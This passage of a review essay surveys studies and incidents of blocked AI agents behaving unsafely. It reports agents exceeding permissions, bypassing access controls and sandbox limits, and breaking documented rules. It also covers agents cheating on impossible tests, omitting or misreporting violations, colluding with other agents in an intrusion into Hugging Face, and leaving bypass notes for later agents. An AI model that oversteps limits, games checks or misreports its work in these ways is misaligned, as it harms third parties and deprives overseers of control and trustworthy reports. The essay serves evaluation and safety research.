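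8.9*s* > 0.044*H*(1 − *s*)

If half of all faults are persistent, the tool is worth using as long as a premature handoff is less of a burden than about 200 calls. If only one fault in ten is persistent, the limit is about 22 calls, and interrupting a person unnecessarily could easily be a greater burden than that.

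## Unsafe workarounds by blocked agents

Some blocked agents finish the task by doing something they had no permission to do, instead of recovering or asking for help. Such an *unsafe workaround* can be as minor as editing a locked file or as serious as breaking into another company's computers. A benchmark that counts only completed tasks scores these workarounds as successes.

### Why a wider search reaches forbidden solutions

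Suppose that only an administrator may change the settings file in the calendar task, and the agent has 20 ideas for making the failing test pass. Two of them, changing the settings anyway and rewriting the test to expect the wrong time, would work but are forbidden. If six of the 18 permitted ideas would also work, an agent that tries ideas in random order and stops at its first success has a 2/8 = 25% chance of ending with a forbidden one.

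If only forbidden ideas can succeed, the agent has a 45% chance of reaching one within five attempts and a 76% chance within ten. Persistence and varied ideas help an agent escape an impasse, but they also make it more likely to reach a forbidden idea unless it rules those out before trying them.

Changing the representation of a problem carries a similar risk. People solve the matchstick problem III = III + III by dropping a rule that nobody set. An agent that treats a locked file as an unnecessary assumption will also find new moves, so it has to distinguish the limits it assumed from those someone imposed.

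### Harmless errors and unsafe responses

In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when an ordinary error blocks a simple request. Nobody attacked the agents or asked them for anything harmful. The seven errors were a missing file, a missing software package, a file the agent's account could not read, a file that needed administrator rights, a missing web page, a page that loaded without the requested details, and a website that refused further requests.

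The agents ran on eight models in four harnesses, with a small extra trial of Claude Opus 4.8. Of 2,000 runs with an error, 1,297 (64.9%) contained at least one unsafe behaviour of medium or high severity. These behaviours included searching unrelated files, contacting strangers and getting around access controls.

The same requests led to almost no harmful behaviour when agents met no errors. In 406 successful runs without errors, the grader found one behaviour of medium severity and none of high severity. Errors made runs two to three times as long, which gave agents more chances to misbehave, but length explains little of the difference, because the rate of harmful steps was also about 160 times as high (66.8 per 1,000 steps in runs with errors, compared with 0.41 in successful runs without them).

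During preparations for the study, an agent running on GPT-5.2 could not find a text file on a researcher's website, so it searched the researcher's public code and read every text file there. One file contained a safety benchmark with requests for dangerous information. OpenAI blocked the account the agent was using, and the matter eventually reached the university's administration and campus security.

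Agents left about half of the medium- and high-severity behaviours out of their final reports. They omitted 41% of the behaviours they had carried out successfully, so failed attempts alone do not explain the omissions. With GPT-5 as the model, agents in the Codex harness disclosed 86% of these behaviours and agents in Magentic-One disclosed 54%, so the harness may be partly responsible.

Jha and colleagues ran GPT-5 at four levels of reasoning effort and found that more reasoning did not reduce unsafe behaviour. Among OpenAI's models, five of the 13 kinds of unsafe behaviour became more common as the models became more capable. The evidence for that trend is limited because the other models had far fewer runs than GPT-5.

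### What counted as severe

A language model graded severity using a codebook the researchers wrote. On a sample of 260 behaviours, it agreed with human experts on 89.2% of severity ratings. A second model, from another developer, regraded 150 runs in which the first had found unsafe behaviour, and also found some in 82% of them.

Agreement shows that the grader applied the codebook consistently, but some of the codebook's rules are debatable. The codebook does not allow a rating of "low" for getting around remote access controls, seeking higher privileges, weakening the security of a connection, or disclosing private content. In one scenario, the user asks for a value from a protected file. An agent that gives the user this value has disclosed private content under the codebook, even though the user may have been entitled to it.

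The codebook also counts advice, so an agent that stops at a locked file and tells the user which command would unlock it gets a medium rating for unsafe instructions. Some of these messages could be seen as reasonable escalations. The grader flagged unsafe instructions in 42 of GPT-5's 72 runs with the unreadable file.

The overall rate also depends on the mix of errors. The missing web page accounted for 120 of the 228 GPT-5 runs with errors in each main harness. In Codex, the most common problem in those 120 runs was an unsupported claim, such as asserting without evidence that the data did not exist. Such a claim is careless, but much less serious than bypassing an access control. The missing package led to only six flagged behaviours in 72 runs, and the incomplete page led to only four in 72 runs.

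The 64.9% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often blocked agents do serious harm. The contrast with the error-free runs is stronger evidence, because the same grader applied the same codebook to both sets of runs.

### Rules that stand in the way of finishing

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents written rules, whereas agents in the error scenarios often had to infer what they were allowed to do. It has 97 scenarios set in seven fictional organisations, with internal documents, work tools and messages between colleagues. In each scenario, a user hands over a task and leaves, and the agent can complete the task only by breaking a rule that the user has no authority to waive. For example, a payment might require two signatures but have only one. Everyone who could approve an exception is away, so the agent should do the permitted part, stop and report.

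The rule was in an internal document in one version of each scenario and in the user's request in another. Code checked the tools' logs and the server's final state for violations of the rule, so the violation rates do not depend on a language model's judgement.

Lee and colleagues ran agents on 12 open models with and without "persistence". With persistence, the harness kept its standard instructions to complete the work, the user's request ended with a sentence telling the agent not to leave the task unfinished, and the harness sent the agent back to work up to six times if it stopped early. Each re-prompt stated that it did not come from the user.

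| Where the rule appeared | Violations without persistence | Violations with persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| User's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |

Persistence raised violations in both versions, but where the rule appeared made a bigger difference. With persistence, agents broke documented rules about five times as often as the same rules stated by the user.

These averages combine two very different groups of models. Without persistence, six models broke documented rules in 50–66% of runs and the other six in 0.5–6.2%. With persistence, the rates ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b. A low rate can also mean that an agent attempted little. The smaller gpt-oss-20b often used none of the work tools, so in some runs it appeared to follow the rules only because it didn't do the task.

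In 98.3% of the documented-rule violations with persistence, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used a work tool. In 87 of 98 such violations sampled, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning. One agent noted that an emergency payment option was only for payments a bank had returned, then used it for a payment that lacked a signature. In its final report, the agent described this as following the documentation. When the rule came from the user instead of the documentation, the same model followed it through six re-prompts.

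In 439 matched pairs of runs, the agent broke the rule only in the run with persistence. Half of these violations came when the agent had received only its initial instructions, so re-prompts can account for at most the other half. Some of the 439 are probably due to chance, because each task ran only once per condition and the published rates imply that in about 85 other pairs the agent broke the rule only in the run without persistence.

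As a further check, the harness sent the automated notice without the instruction to continue. In 23 of 24 comparisons, violations did not differ significantly from those without persistence, which suggests that the interruption was not the cause.

A language model also read the final reports for 178 of the violations that occurred only with persistence. In 60, the agent claimed to have complied with the rule, and in 67 it disclosed the violation, with or without an excuse. Most of the others described the action without calling it a violation. The sample included at most ten pairs per model and rule position, so these figures don't show how common each kind of report was overall.

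### Coding tasks that only cheating can pass

An agent that passes a test may have solved the problem or faked a solution, and telling which can take careful reading. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) points out that impossible tasks avoid this difficulty, because any reported success must come from a shortcut.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, used this principle to measure cheating. They changed the tests for tasks from two coding benchmarks to contradict the task descriptions. For example, the description might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers while a test requires it to reject 7. They told agents that the description took priority. For tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, they confirmed that the known correct solution failed the altered tests.

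In 2025, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of SWE-bench tasks when one expected value in the tests had been changed to a wrong one, but on only 2.9% of short, self-contained puzzles with the same kind of change. On puzzles with two contradictory tests, it cheated 92% of the time under one of the looser prompts and 1% under a prompt that told it to stop and explain any flawed test. A cheating rate therefore depends on the kind of task and the prompt as well as the model.

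Results for newer models vary just as much. *ALEval* reran 103 of the puzzles on six models from 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated on 92.2%, GPT-5.4 on 80.6% and GLM 5.1 on 75.7%, while Grok 4.20, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3.6 Plus each cheated on less than 5%.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested newer models on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not cheat in any of their 240 runs and reported the contradictory test in 238. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 of its 120 runs, but never picked the shortcut when asked to choose what to do in 200 written dilemmas, which suggests that asking a model how it would behave is a poor substitute for observing it.

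Agents may be more likely to admit cheating when asked than to volunteer it. When *ALEval* asked models directly, they admitted it in 263 of 267 cases. In the other study, agents clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 72 of 264 runs in which they cheated. But in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, models asked directly about cheating on hacking tasks did not consistently acknowledge it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

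Agents also cheat on tasks that have honest solutions. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 cheated on 1.3% of Terminal-Bench tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 12.8%. Cheating had generally increased across successive models, but that trend ended with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so more capable models do not necessarily cheat more.

### OpenAI's long-running model

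When the OpenAI model that disproved the unit distance conjecture reached the limits of its sandbox, it often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox. OpenAI, which reported this in July 2026, said earlier models would stop and return to the user.

In one internal test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to post them to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access and then posted its results to GitHub, which earlier models had given up on doing.

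This task was possible, since the model could have posted to Slack and stopped. The model had two conflicting instructions, followed the wrong one, and treated the barrier as a technical problem. In another case, it deliberately got around a security check while trying to obtain other systems' private solutions.

OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures it had seen into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs and gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can pause the work, because a series of actions can do harm even when each looks acceptable on its own.

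When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be minor. It then restored limited access. Because OpenAI made several changes at once and published no rates, the replay cannot establish which changes helped.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In the same month, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were attempting ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether an agent can exploit a particular flaw in a program. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. An internal research model, trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents, was responsible for most of the intrusion, and GPT-5.6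 Sol played a smaller part.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an experiment with tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another. About 1,200 of them found a shared message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there. The agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators, two researchers from METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI.

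Many of them had unintentionally been given impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other to come up:

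(93% / 198) / (7% / 700) ≈ 47

Impossibility alone may not explain the difference. Agents probably worked longer on these tasks, and OpenAI also found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to take part in the message board.

The two investigations differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to find solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the required answers without solving the tasks. They found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would check how they had obtained their answers.

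Training also contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI found cases in which a tool or internet connection did not work as intended, the agent completed the task by an unauthorised route, and training rewarded it. This kind of probing became more common during one training run. In late June, a security alert led staff to unauthorised activity by agents on the same benchmark. They missed this chance to intervene because they decided the run did not need to stop.

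OpenAI has since restricted network access, strengthened the isolation of risky runs and extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions to training and testing. It aims to alert staff, who can end the experiment, within 30 minutes of the monitor detecting a problem. It is also changing training to discourage unsafe behaviour and make models more honest about their failures. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

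In a preliminary experiment, agents were more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when OpenAI used the harness and instructions from its commercial products. This suggests that the test conditions contributed a great deal to the attacks, though OpenAI changed the harness and instructions together, so their separate effects are unknown.

Like OpenAI, AISI set an impossible task by accident. A mistake made a hacking test unsolvable, and the model tried to reach the institute's own testing systems from an outside service. The attempt triggered an alert and did no damage.

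### Which causes the experiments isolate

The incidents suggest several causes, but many of them were present at once. Controlled comparisons can separate some of them:

| Possible cause | Most direct comparison | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An obstacle | The same requests with and without an error | Whether it matters that no permitted solution exists |
| Instructions to finish | The same tasks with and without persistence | The separate effects of the three changes |
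| No accepted way to stop | Impossible tasks with and without an option to hand over | The effect of the option without instructions to use it |
| Training for completion | None | Whether different training would have prevented the behaviour |
| Influence between agents | None | What the same agents would have done alone |

There is fairly strong evidence that agents cheat less when they have an accepted way to stop. Zhong and colleagues let agents end an impossible task by flagging it for a person. On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, cheating fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, an older OpenAI model, but much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Flagging a task also left an agent fewer chances to cheat because it ended the run, but this probably explains only a little of the fall. Allowing several attempts instead of one had raised cheating only from 33% to 38% on average.

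The escalation tool and instructions that Chen and colleagues tested also made unsafe requests much rarer. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) describes a design that could help separate the causes, with one condition offering only a way to escalate and another only a written policy against cheating. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also lists "Difficult tasks without a safe exit" in its account of what happened.

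Working for a long time is neither necessary nor sufficient for unsafe behaviour. When Chen and colleagues tested agents with a persistent barrier and no escalation tool, Gemini 3.5 Flash made unsafe requests in 18.0% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 4.1%, although it usually stopped soon after it had enough evidence. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept working longer than either model but made unsafe requests less often.

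The large differences between models on identical tasks must come partly from how developers build and train them, but these differences don't show which part of training matters. OpenAI's records come closest to showing this, because unauthorised probing increased while training sometimes rewarded it. Researchers could test directly whether such rewards matter by training two copies of a model on the same tasks and rewarding unauthorised solutions in only one.

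Some agents also appear to respond to whether anyone will check their work. *Why do models task game* asked DeepSeek V4 Pro to speed up a web dashboard and to leave the work as a draft if it missed the speed target. In one run, the agent met the target by making the display wrong, after repeatedly noting that the automatic checks would not catch this. The researchers report that the model's beliefs about oversight influenced such behaviour. Because only two of 77 runs in the initial test showed this pattern, they claim only that it can happen.

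Influence between agents is the hardest cause to assess. Wijk and colleagues report that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined it, usually soon after reading about it. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but wanted to help the others. These agents had already looked for ways to cheat, so agents that hadn't might have been less willing to join. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse around 1,300 very long transcripts.

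An experimenter could isolate this influence by giving agents the same impossible task in three conditions: alone, with an empty message board, and with a board where other agents recommend a forbidden solution. If violations rose only in the third condition, the messages would probably be the cause.

### What a test has to record

A success rate can rank agents in the wrong order when some of the tasks are impossible. Suppose two agents each attempt 100 solvable tasks and 100 impossible ones, with these invented results:

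| Outcome | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable task, permitted solution | 80 | 70 |
| Solvable task, unsafe workaround | 0 | 15 |
| Impossible task, unsafe workaround | 10 | 60 |
| Impossible task, honest stop | 90 | 40 |

Agent A passes 90 of the 200 tasks (45%) and agent B passes 145 (72.5%). If only permitted solutions and honest stops count, A scores 85% and B 55%. To score agents this way, the experimenter has to know whether each task is solvable. Running a known permitted solution in the agent's own environment would confirm that a task is solvable and reveal accidental faults like the ones at OpenAI and AISI. A task that no model has solved may still have a solution, so experimenters should not label it impossible without proof.

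Evaluations also need to record what the agent was permitted to do, where the rule appeared, and whether the agent had read it. Without this record, evaluators can't distinguish an agent that missed a rule from one that ignored it. Blocked attempts should be counted separately from successful ones, because they show a willingness to break the rule even if they do no harm. Tasks without the rule can help identify agents that get a perfect safety score by never doing anything.

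**Side effects** of a workaround can outlast the run. In the small trial of Claude Opus 4.8, one agent saved instructions for getting around a network block in notes that later agents would read. Its final report mentioned the workaround but not the notes. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), an agent removed a file's write protection after the system refused an edit. It completed the work without ever telling the user, and the finished code would have looked normal. An experimenter can find such changes by comparing files, accounts, permissions and sent messages before and after a run.

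To measure honest reporting, the experimenter must compare the agent's report with a log the agent cannot change. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, though all of these seemed to be small trials. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. These findings may differ because the two groups examined different records.

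Detecting rare violations takes many runs. The two Claude models that never cheated on the impossible coding tasks had 120 runs each, so their true cheating rates could still be as high as about 2.5%. At that rate, 20,000 agents would commit about 500 violations. If agents can communicate, their runs are also not independent, because one agent's discovery can change what hundreds of others do.

A test that deliberately blocks agents can cause harm. Lee and colleagues ran theirs in containers with no internet access and used invented people and organisations. Jha and colleagues left most of the internet reachable, but later published their software with outside connections switched off by default. Experimenters should also use fake credentials and give someone the authority to halt every run as soon as an agent leaves its permitted environment.

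Giving agents a way to stop makes a test safer but may change the behaviour the test is meant to measure. Experimenters who want to know what agents do without that option should test this separately, in a sandbox that cannot reach real systems.
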